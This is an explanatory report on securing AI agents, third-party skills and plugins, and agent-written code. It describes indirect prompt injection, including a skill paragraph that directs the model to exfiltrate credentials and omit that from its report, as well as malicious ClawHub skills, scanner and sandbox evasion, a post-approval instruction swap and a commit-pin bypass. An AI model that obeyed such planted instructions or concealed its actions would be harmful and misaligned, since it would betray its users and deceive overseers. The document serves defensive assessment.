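# Validating third-party AI agents and agent-written code

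## What is being checked, and against which threats

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Engineers call this program the harness. It supplies the tools, instructions, memory and permissions, and the model's actions pass through it. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can also open the mailbox, find the invoice, compare it with the order and prepare the payment. Companies now buy whole agents from vendors, extend them with add-ons written by strangers, and run software that agents produce. Validating any of these means gathering evidence, before and after release, that it does its job without giving attackers access.

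### One agent, one add-on, one script

A firm that uses a vendor's AI agent has to judge the model, harness, instructions and permissions in combination, because the same model can do very different damage with different permissions. For example, a small firm's accounts clerk might use an invoice agent whose vendor combined one company's model with another's harness and wrote the instructions. Each morning the agent reads the supplier mailbox, matches invoices against orders and queues payments for the clerk to approve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes how an injected instruction that does little inside a tightly confined agent could leak data from one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

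Suppliers send PDFs in awkward layouts, so the agent installs an add-on that reads them. The add-on might be a skill, which is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format, describes how skills load in stages. At startup the agent has only the name and description of each installed skill. When a task seems to fit a skill, the agent reads the full instructions, then opens further files as needed. It can also run a bundled script without the model ever reading the code.

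Add-ons also include plugins and MCP servers. A plugin is an installable bundle that may contain skills, scripts and tool connections. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It may run on someone else's machine, in which case the firm's invoices are sent there. The protocol has become the de facto standard for such connections, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency. People find add-ons in a marketplace, a public catalogue that some call a registry.

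The ordinary software packages that the add-on's scripts import also need checking. In March 2026, LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach their language models, contained a backdoor for three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times during that time, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

At the end of the month the clerk wants one payment file for the bank. The agent writes forty lines of Python that add up the approved invoices and produce the file. The file looks right, nobody at the firm reads Python, and the clerk now runs the script every month. This code has no vendor, no maintainer and no other users who might have noticed a fault.

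### Why ordinary software assurance only partly fits

Engineers already know how to review code, test it, sign it and limit what it can reach, and much of this applies to agents and the code they write. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, conventional controls work well for the execution environment and access to tools, but the model and the harness fail in probabilistic ways that older methods did not anticipate.

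One problem is that written instructions work like code. A database engine keeps commands separate from data, and a programmer can guarantee that it never executes what a stranger types into a form. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text before it. In the post's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a CV or a supplier's PDF, to make it act against its user.

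An attacker doesn't need to hide malicious instructions in a skill, because the skill's text enters the model's instructions by design. In an August 2026 guide to plugins for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the software company Red Hat prints two versions of a skill that checks a project's settings. The second has an extra paragraph that directs the model to collect cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and leave the step out of its report. A scanner that looks for dangerous code misses the paragraph because it is plain English. A human reader can catch it by asking why a settings check needs credentials. A scanner can also use a language model to read prose, so Red Hat goes too far in concluding that there is no automated defence against such instructions. But that kind of scanner can be manipulated in the same way as the agent it protects.

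An agent can also behave differently on the same input, which the Australian Signals Directorate attributes to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context and changes in the environment. Suppose a doctored invoice diverts the agent one time in a hundred. A tester who tries it in 100 independent runs has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of seeing no failure. It takes about 300 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their stated goal, instead of a pass or a fail. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the rate may not carry over to daily use.

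Permissions are another concern. A phone's operating system keeps one app out of another's files, but Claude Code plugins can execute arbitrary code with the user's own privileges, as Anthropic's *Discover plugins* warns. Red Hat adds that the user agrees only to an installation, but trust then passes down a chain in which a skill can invoke a command, the command a script, and the script a remote server. The invoice add-on needs to read PDFs, but on the clerk's computer it can probably read everything the clerk can.

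### A threat model for the invoice agent

No check can establish that an agent is safe against everything, so a tester first writes a threat model that describes who might attack, by what route, with what powers and why. The invoice firm's threat model could look like this:

| Who | Route | Powers at the outset | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posing as a supplier | Text inside an emailed invoice | Can send the firm mail | A payment to the wrong account, or a copy of the mailbox |
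| The add-on's author, or a thief who holds the author's account | The add-on's instructions, scripts or next update | Whatever the clerk's login can reach | Passwords, bank details, lasting access |
| An outsider who guesses how the script works | An odd file name or invoice field that the script handles carelessly | Can send the firm mail | Control of the clerk's computer, or an altered payment file |
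| Nobody | A misread total or a bug | The agent's own permissions | None, but the money still goes astray |

An attacker can reach the payment system through a low-risk tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar hypothetical case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step. The agencies behind the guidance recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent is one click away from the firm's bank account, so it arguably falls outside that advice.

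A rule of thumb helps rank the rows. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of three properties the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of them without human approval. The invoice agent has all three, so Meta's rule requires the clerk's approval. The firm could also limit payments to bank accounts already on file, which would remove most of what a false supplier hopes to gain.

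People often disagree about whether something is a vulnerability because they assume different threat models. Red Hat reports that Pluto Security researchers examined Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that reads rule files from a project folder and passes their contents to the model through a trusted channel. The researchers planted five files that looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak local secrets. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed because the user had already confirmed that the folder was trustworthy, so a test built on its threat model would count the result as a pass. That position is coherent, but it makes the user solely responsible for spotting malicious files, when they have only clicked through a dialog and probably haven't read every file in the folder.

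### The OWASP list

Few firms write a threat model from scratch. OWASP, a volunteer security community best known for its lists of web risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) reported that the list had more than 100 contributors and a review board that included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The ten entries have codes from ASI01 to ASI10.

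- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker plants text that turns the agent towards the attacker's goal.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, for instance by deleting valid records.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent acts with credentials or rights beyond what its task needs.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, prompt, model or outside agent that the system loads contains malicious behaviour.
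- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: crafted input leads the agent to write or run harmful code.
- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: false information enters the agent's memory or context and steers its later work.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one fault or malicious event spreads through linked agents and does more harm as it goes.
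- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people approve something harmful because the agent's output sounds authoritative.
- ASI10, Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose and acts on its own, sometimes while concealing it.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) names a real incident for six of its ten risks. For ASI01 it gives EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out a user's data without the user clicking anything. For ASI09, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example that could have come from the invoice firm. An assistant influenced by a poisoned memory entry reports that a supplier payment meets policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. A threat model that relies on the clerk's approval therefore has to cover what the clerk reads before approving.

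The categories overlap. OWASP ties prompt injection to six of the ten, as Help Net Security noted in June 2026. A script that adds up the wrong column, with no attacker involved, has no category of its own, though ASI08 would cover the spread of its error through linked agents. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications comes closer to covering this mistake with its entry on misinformation, which includes faulty output that ends up in generated code.

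These rankings rely mostly on expert judgement. For the August 2026 edition of the language-model list, OWASP gave votes 75% of the weight and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection kept first place although few recorded incidents involved it. OWASP attributes the low number to companies defending against it so hard that few attacks succeed. That may be right, but the low number could also mean that voters overrate the risk. The list doesn't show how well public tests cover the threats it names.

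### Five ways of checking

Reading an add-on's files is the check that takes the least effort. A static scan reads them without running them, and a human reviewer can do the same more slowly. A scan's usefulness depends heavily on its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. In a marketplace of 10,000 add-ons, 100 of them malicious, a scanner that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest also raises 495 false alarms. A reviewer who finds that five in six alerts are false will soon stop looking closely. A pass shows only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous in the version it scanned.

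Dynamic analysis runs an add-on in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a running program can reach, and monitors what it does. The PDF reader can then try to open a password file without finding a real one. Engineers run two kinds of test on agent-written code. Functional tests check whether the code does its job, which for the clerk's script means getting the totals right. Security tests check whether it resists a particular misuse, such as an invoice whose file name contains a command. The script could pass every functional test and still fail that security test. Passing any of these checks shows only that the program behaved acceptably on the inputs tried, in that environment, while it was being observed.

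Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. It suits whole agents best because it tests the model, harness and tools together. For example, a red team would send the invoice firm doctored PDFs and check whether any trigger a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate advises testers to base their scenarios on a threat model and to vary the agent's autonomy, tools and environment. A pass means that these attackers, with the time, skill and access they had, did not reach their goal, or succeeded no more often than the reported rate.

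Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, not just a sample. For the script, the specification might require that the payment file contain every approved invoice exactly once and that its total equal their sum. If the clerk also wanted credit notes subtracted but nobody wrote that down, a script that ignores them will still pass. Nobody can yet write such a specification for the whole agent, whose task amounts to handling invoices sensibly.

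Provenance and pinning checks can show that a component is the one its named maker published, unaltered, but they don't test its behaviour, so a dishonest maker's component passes too. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a component and from which source. Sigstore, for example, signs software with short-lived certificates tied to an identity and records each signature in a public log. Pinning fixes a component to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash of its contents, so that any change can be detected. Accounts of current practice conflict. Red Hat describes the Claude Code marketplace as having no central vetting and no pinning, while Anthropic's documentation describes automated safety screening for its community marketplace and a pin to a specific commit, or saved version, for each plugin. Anthropic's description of the community marketplace is more specific and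 presumably the better guide.

### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among five parties, including the model developer, the deployer, users and third parties. The model developer anticipates how others will use the model, assesses general risks and works on resistance to prompt injection and poisoned memory. The deployer, which serves the agent to users, runs it in a sandbox, grants it the fewest privileges it needs, validates inputs and outputs, watches for odd behaviour and keeps logs where appropriate. The vendor is the deployer in the example, though a firm that runs the agent on its own computers takes on some of this work. Users choose the tasks and permissions, and the more access they grant, the more damage the agent could do. Third parties, such as the bank whose website the agent visits, may be able to detect the limits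 of the agent's authority.

The fifth party is tooling and harness providers, which the brief defines as those who supply tools and harnesses for others to integrate. The brief assigns them no tasks, even though it describes the harness as a natural control point for monitoring, verification, logging and enforcement, because agent actions pass through it. A harness provider could refuse to run an add-on's script outside a sandbox, or stop a payment to an unknown account, regardless of the model's output. These controls would help the invoice firm more than most advice to users would.

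One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic makes the Claude models, the Claude Code harness and the catalogues from which people install plugins, yet it still tells users in its documentation to make sure they trust plugins before installing them, because it "can't verify that they work as intended". Red Hat puts most of the responsibility on the add-on's maintainer, who should require a second person to review every change before it is merged. The clerk can do little more than look for signs of such care.

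The brief doesn't assign anyone to check the script. If something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the clerk's request, and the clerk can blame the vendor's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations write legal accountability and ownership of risk into their policies before they deploy an agent. If a firm has not done so, the risk stays with whoever runs the script each month.

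## Scanning skills on the ClawHub marketplace

The invoice firm's PDF reader would probably come from a marketplace, and ClawHub is one of the few whose checks outsiders have studied in detail. It is the public catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and connect it to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills on ClawHub in March and 65,175 in June. Nearly 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, so anyone choosing one of these had to rely mostly on the marketplace's own screening.

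### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. An OpenClaw agent helped with the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills and traced 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and automatic updaters, and their documentation looked professional. Their instructions listed another program to install first, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

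The malware was hosted on outside servers, so a scan of a skill's own files would find only the instruction to fetch it. Three of the remaining six skills used a similar fake tool. Two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, and it ran during ordinary searches. The last posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which held its credentials, to an outside address.

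By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Attackers had also begun disguising them as PDF tools, so the invoice firm could have picked one.

### VirusTotal, ClawScan and the skills that got through

The same month, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files against dozens of antivirus engines. According to the OpenClaw project, the marketplace packs each new skill into one archive and looks up the archive's hash in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has no analysis of it, ClawHub uploads the archive. A feature called Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, then reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what the code does, such as downloading programs or opening sensitive files. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious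 ones. It rescans every skill daily in case a clean one turns malicious.

ClawHub also added ClawScan, its own review by a language model. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, a post by the security firm CertiK, which examined the marketplace's public code in March, quotes the prompt behind the AI review: "You are not a malware classifier. You are an incoherence detector." The model checks whether a skill's stated purpose fits what it installs and requests. It should fail a PDF reader that requests a cloud password, but it may well pass one with a dangerous bug, because the bug doesn't conflict with reading PDFs.

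Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for users of the trading site TradingView and delivered a password stealer for Macs. They used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, which had been public for three months, yet ClawHub's automated audit passed one and returned no verdict on the other.

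A third skill, omnicogg, contained a file so large that many scanners skip it, and VirusTotal passed the skill. The security company JFrog had publicly reported omnicogg in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. The marketplace only needed to act on JFrog's report, so this failure had little to do with scanning.

The other two skills contained no conventional malware. Money-radar offered advice on banks and brokerages. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server, along with an instruction to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without editing the skill. Letssendit got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for a token launch, in which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. An antivirus engine would find nothing in either skill,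 because the harm comes from the agent's ordinary advice and payments.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. The screening missed these five, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so the miss rate is unknown.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses fixed rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. OpenClaw says each new version of a skill now goes through SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own static scan before publication. ClawScan, now an agent built on OpenAI's Codex, weighs the three results together with the skill's origin and moderation history. It then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious and writes a Skill Card, a page that records who published the skill and what it can do. SkillSpector's findings alone do not block a skill.

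In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, released scan results for 67,453 skills. ClawScan labelled 206 of them malicious and 25,504 suspicious. Only 468 skills drew a flag from all three scanners, and 81.9% of flagged skills drew one from a single scanner. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills labelled malicious and SkillSpector only 7%, whereas SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, with VirusTotal finding known malware and SkillSpector finding risky instructions and permissions. That seems right, but the dataset can't show how accurate any of the scanners is, because ClawScan received their results before it issued its verdicts.

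Xiong and Zhang measured the scanners' accuracy against the judgement of two reviewers, with five and seven years' experience, who labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. The reviewers flagged any skill that raised a concrete concern deserving human review, so a skill did not have to be malicious to be flagged. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the static scan 22%. The reviewers also flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, so the percentages may not hold for newer or frequently updated skills. The study will be harder for outsiders to repeat because the public archive of skill files went offline between March and June.

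More than a third of ClawHub's skills carried the suspicious label at the end of May, which makes the label easy to ignore. Another catalogue, skills.sh, displays audits by outside firms. One of these, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *nemoclaw-user* (2026), explains a false alarm in which a static rule flagged a phrase typical of prompt injection. The file contained the phrase only because it described how to detect such attacks. An explanation like this gives users more information than a coloured badge.

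### Behavioral Integrity Verification

Unit 42's parent company has also tried to check more systematically whether a skill does what its description promises. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares a skill's metadata, which describes it to users, with its code and instructions, which determine what the agent does. The comparison uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities in seven groups: network access, files, running other programs, reading environment settings, encoding data, credentials, and instructions that try to control the agent.

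The method first builds a set D of declared capabilities. A conventional program reads the structured fields, and a language model reads the prose description. Filters discard any capability the model reports without a supporting quotation from the text. The method then builds a set A of actual capabilities. Code analysers search the scripts, and a language model searches the instructions for content such as orders to override the user's choices. For Python, the analysers also follow data through the program, for example from a stored password through an encoding step to a network connection.

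Capabilities in A but not in D are undisclosed, and those in D but not in A are declared but unused. Suppose the invoice firm's PDF reader declares only that it reads files, but its script also reads credentials and sends data out. Then D is {read files}, A is {read files, read credentials, send data}, and the reader has two undisclosed capabilities. If data flows between them, the method also records a chain. A scanner that checks one capability at a time may pass both, because reading a file and opening a connection are each routine.

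The last stage classifies the intent behind the mismatches that earlier steps had grouped into categories. Fifteen rules settle 45.9% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 classifies the rest. The model receives the skill's full list of mismatches so that it can detect multi-stage attacks. The classifier looks for ten known combinations, such as stealing a password and then sending it out.

Wu and colleagues ran the method on 49,943 ClawHub skills and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. Of the 163,754 mismatches that the classifier labelled, it attributed 81.1% to causes such as documentation errors and leftover template text, and classified 18.9% as adversarial. A single skill can have many mismatches, so 18.9% is not the share of skills that are malicious. Multi-stage attack chains appeared in 2,490 skills, or 5.0%. Two patterns, both ending in data leaving the machine, appeared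 in 70.5% of those. A marketplace could therefore require accurate declarations for every skill and reserve human review for the 5% with attack chains.

The classifier's judgments also varied by type of mismatch. It labeled 96% of undisclosed instructions meant to control the agent as adversarial, compared with 10% of undisclosed file operations. A marketplace that applied one threshold to both would either send reviewers too many harmless file operations or let through attempts to hijack the agent.

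These are the classifier's predictions, and nobody ran the skills to confirm them. A blinded human study checked 150 of the mismatches but none of the judgements of intent. The method also records what kind of data leaves a skill but not where it goes, so a weather skill that sends its access key to its own weather service looks much like one that sends the key to a thief. This could inflate the adversarial share. Skills that hide their code from analysis can escape detection, and Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* concedes that the pipeline is not robust against an attacker who has read the paper.

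Wu and colleagues also tested the method as a malware detector on 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. It caught 93% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. But 360 of the malicious skills were synthetic attacks that the researchers had generated with published methods, and the method caught 64% of the 44 real ones. The same language model caught only 32% of the real ones when it read the raw files in one pass, without the structured comparison.

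### SkillDetonate

All the checks so far read a skill's files, and attackers can change how files look. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that disguised versions of 1,613 malicious skills passed every scanner tested more than 90% of the time. The paper's alternative, SkillDetonate, uses dynamic analysis. It has an agent carry out the skill's instructions in a sandbox and records, at the operating system level, which files programs open or change, which programs start and where data goes. It bases its verdict on those events rather than on a language model's assessment of the skill.

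The sandbox contains no real secrets. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as a store of login keys, SkillDetonate returns a numbered marker instead of the contents. It then treats everything a program writes after reading marked data as marked too, so encrypting the data doesn't hide it. The language model sees only the marker. If that marker later turns up in something the agent sends, it must have come from the sensitive file.

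SkillDetonate flags any skill that breaks either of two rules. The confidentiality rule forbids marked data from reaching a server outside an approved list. The integrity rule lets the agent write only to approved folders once it has read the skill, and forbids installing or running programs from untrusted sources. A PDF reader that opens an invoice and returns the text would pass. One that also read the login keys and contacted an unknown server would fail, even if its files looked harmless.

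Some skills write new instructions for themselves to a file while they run. SkillDetonate detects the new file and has the agent follow it in the same session. Without this feature, detection of one class of disguised skills fell from 95% to 30%. SkillDetonate also flagged 16% of harmless skills without the markers, compared with 2% with them, because many harmless skills also open sensitive files or connect to the internet.

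Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills from a test set called SkillJect, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It caught 97% on average and wrongly flagged 3 of 150 harmless runs (2%). A popular static scanner from Cisco caught 64% of the undisguised malicious skills and at most 24% of either disguised form. SkillDetonate caught 89% of malicious skills disguised with another team's method.

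The researchers then ran it on 622 real malicious skills whose effects they could reproduce on a Linux machine, and it caught 87.6%. The Cisco scanner caught 98.6% of the same skills, but its rate fell to about 10% once the researchers disguised them. Static scanning is therefore still a good way to catch malicious skills that aren't disguised. It is also quicker, taking about 21 seconds per skill against 153 for the sandbox. One sandbox would need about 119 days to get through the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's dataset, and a hundred sandboxes would need a little over a day. That is practical for a marketplace, but not for a firm that needs a single skill the same day.

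Most misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction and didn't follow it, so there was no attack to observe. A pass therefore depends partly on the model in the sandbox, and another model might follow the same instruction on the clerk's computer. Other skills did nothing because they relied on a server that had gone offline or an account that the testers had not set up, and a few ran out of time. Ji and colleagues also warn that a skill could detect the sandbox and do nothing malicious until it runs elsewhere.

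### How many skills are malicious

A detector's usefulness depends on how common malicious skills are, and published counts differ widely. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues examined 3,984 skills in February and confirmed 76 malicious payloads by hand. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other catalogues, and Wu and colleagues report that the resulting benchmark lists 157 malicious skills.

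| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, early 2026 | 49,943 | 4,397 | 8.8% |
| ClawScan verdicts, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, January, other catalogues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

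Much of the spread comes from definitions. Wu and colleagues count every skill that their classifier predicts to be malicious, whereas Snyk counts only payloads that a person confirmed. ClawScan puts doubtful cases under a separate "suspicious" label. The marketplace had also removed or blocked the early campaigns by the end of May. Snyk found at least one critical security issue in 534 of its skills (13.4%), so its study could be cited for a rate of 2% or 13%, depending on whether confirmed malicious payloads or critical issues are counted.

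Koi's and Snyk's figures are harder to reconcile, since both checked their findings by hand in the same month. Double counting doesn't explain the gap, because Snyk merged repeated versions of a skill but counted copies under different names separately, much as Koi did. Coverage may explain part of it. Snyk worked from a scraped copy of the catalogue and expects its figure to be too low, because attackers upload malicious skills in batches and a copy can miss a whole batch. Commercial incentives also favour high figures from the security companies, which sell scanning tools, and low ones from the marketplace, which wants people to keep installing skills.

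### The base-rate arithmetic

On the synthetic set, SkillDetonate caught 97% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 72% of its flags would be correct if 5% of the scanned skills were malicious, but only about 20% would be correct if 0.5% were.

| | 5% malicious | 0.5% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 500 | 50 |
| Of these, flagged (97%) | 485 | 48.5 |
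| Harmless skills | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Of these, flagged (2%) | 190 | 199 |
| All flags | 675 | 247.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 20% |

If p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). If p is 0.3%, as ClawScan's verdicts imply, that share drops to about 13%. Automatically blocking every flagged skill would remove about seven harmless skills for each malicious one, so a person has to review flagged skills before the marketplace blocks them.

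When malicious skills are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few attacks. If 0.5% of skills are malicious, a detector that caught all of them with a 2% false-positive rate would be right in only 20% of its flags. Halving the false-positive rate to 1% would raise that to 33%. SkillDetonate's false-positive rate is less certain than its detection rate. Three errors in 150 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%, so if 0.5% of skills are malicious, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 55% down to 8%. The harmless runs also came from the synthetic set, and real skills may behave in more unusual ways.

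Screening skills in stages makes the sandbox's flags more reliable. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a lightweight first filter. If that filter raised the malicious share of skills reaching the sandbox from 0.5% to 5%, then 72% of the skills the sandbox flagged would be malicious. But any skill disguised well enough to evade the static scan would never reach the sandbox.

### Containment before detection

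CertiK concludes instead that some dangerous skills will pass any review, so the platform should limit the damage they can do. A warning label leaves the decision to the user, which CertiK considers acceptable only if the agent's environment already isolates the skill. CertiK points to Apple, which reviews apps but also confines each one on the phone. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and CertiK expects people to switch it off when it keeps interrupting their work. CertiK recommends that OpenClaw isolate third-party skills by default and grant each one only the permissions it has declared. CertiK sells a skill scanner itself, so it has no obvious reason to play down scanning.

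OpenClaw had already acknowledged the limits of scanning before CertiK published its post. When it announced the VirusTotal partnership, it called scanning one layer among several and "not a silver bullet", and advised users to check permissions and start with publishers they trust. OpenClaw and CertiK therefore agree that scanning is insufficient, but they differ on what should protect a user who installs a skill without reading these warnings. CertiK has the better case there. In the table above, a detector that catches 97% of malicious skills still misses 15 of 500, and a single missed skill can steal everything in a user's password store.

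But containment has gaps too. CertiK's separate security report on OpenClaw describes sandbox gaps that appeared independently in several modules because each had its own checking logic. A sandbox also can't confine a program that a person installs by hand, and some ClawHavoc skills asked Mac users to do this. Money-radar would probably survive both approaches, since it needed only permission to fetch a web page, which a financial comparison tool can reasonably request. Catching it would require someone to read its instructions and object to them.

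For the invoice firm's PDF reader, containment is the more useful protection. The reader needs access to only one folder and doesn't need an internet connection. With those limits, it couldn't send out a password even if every scanner had passed it. OpenClaw users who want stricter limits can add them with NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw*, an open-source package that its page describes as an early preview. ClawHub has labeled *nvidia-nemoclaw*, a skill that installs the package, suspicious. The review noted that the skill needs an NVIDIA access key but lists no credentials in its metadata. Wu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch all over the marketplace and mostly attributed it to carelessness.

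## Components that change after approval

Most people who install add-ons don't block their internet access or restrict them to one folder. They rely on a scanner or a colleague to check the add-on before they install it. That approval covers only the files checked at the time. The agent may later run something else because the author has published an update, the owner of a linked web page has rewritten it, or a remote server has begun to offer different tools. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

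### The skill that AIR rewrote

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed how little an attacker needs to exploit this gap. It wrote a skill called brand-landingpage for people who don't program, and described it as a way to build a marketing page with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR then submitted the skill to a marketplace repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 GitHub stars, bookmarks that many people read as endorsements. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the repository's star count. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

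The skill contained no setup steps and told the agent to install a "Stitch SDK" by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by the catalogue skills.sh. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

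Running the skill in a sandbox before publication would probably not have helped, because the agent would have followed the link and found Google's own instructions. A daily rescan like ClawHub's would probably not have helped either, since AIR never changed a file in the package. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because those pages can change. A scanner could flag every skill that sends the agent elsewhere for instructions, but many legitimate skills link to documentation, and reviewers would soon go back to ignoring alerts.

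AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted them from the addresses that the script sent back, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed the number. In *Plugin4Shell*, a September post about a different flaw, AIR later wrote that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", although the script had only collected an email address. The Hacker News advises scepticism about the scale because AIR was launching a managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its write-up.

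AIR's method is better supported than the number of agents it reported reaching, and the swap would have worked the same way with only 260 agents. Three weeks before AIR published, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector of malicious skills, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes. Criminals had also used outside hosting for months, including in the ClawHavoc campaign on ClawHub.

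### Plugin4Shell

Pinning should at least keep the package itself from changing. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue file in which each entry specifies where the agent should fetch a plugin, often from a Git repository. The entry can also include the 40-character hash of one commit. Once a reviewer has read that commit and the marketplace has recorded its hash, every agent should install only that snapshot.

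AIR found in May 2026 that four coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, requested a plugin's pinned commit but didn't check that the code they installed matched it. In the first three, the weakness came from an ambiguity in names. Git lets a branch, a movable line of development, have a name that looks like a commit hash, and it uses the branch when a name could mean either (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). A plugin's owner could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a clean install at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a similar ambiguity in a later step.

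The agents never compared the hash with what they had fetched, so nobody had to break the hash function. Constantin describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is on disk after the fetch and stops unless it matches the pin.

AIR classes the flaw as zero-click remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run code on the victim's machine without the victim doing anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves a pin to a newer commit, the agent repeats the unchecked fetch, and the swapped code reaches people who installed the plugin long ago.

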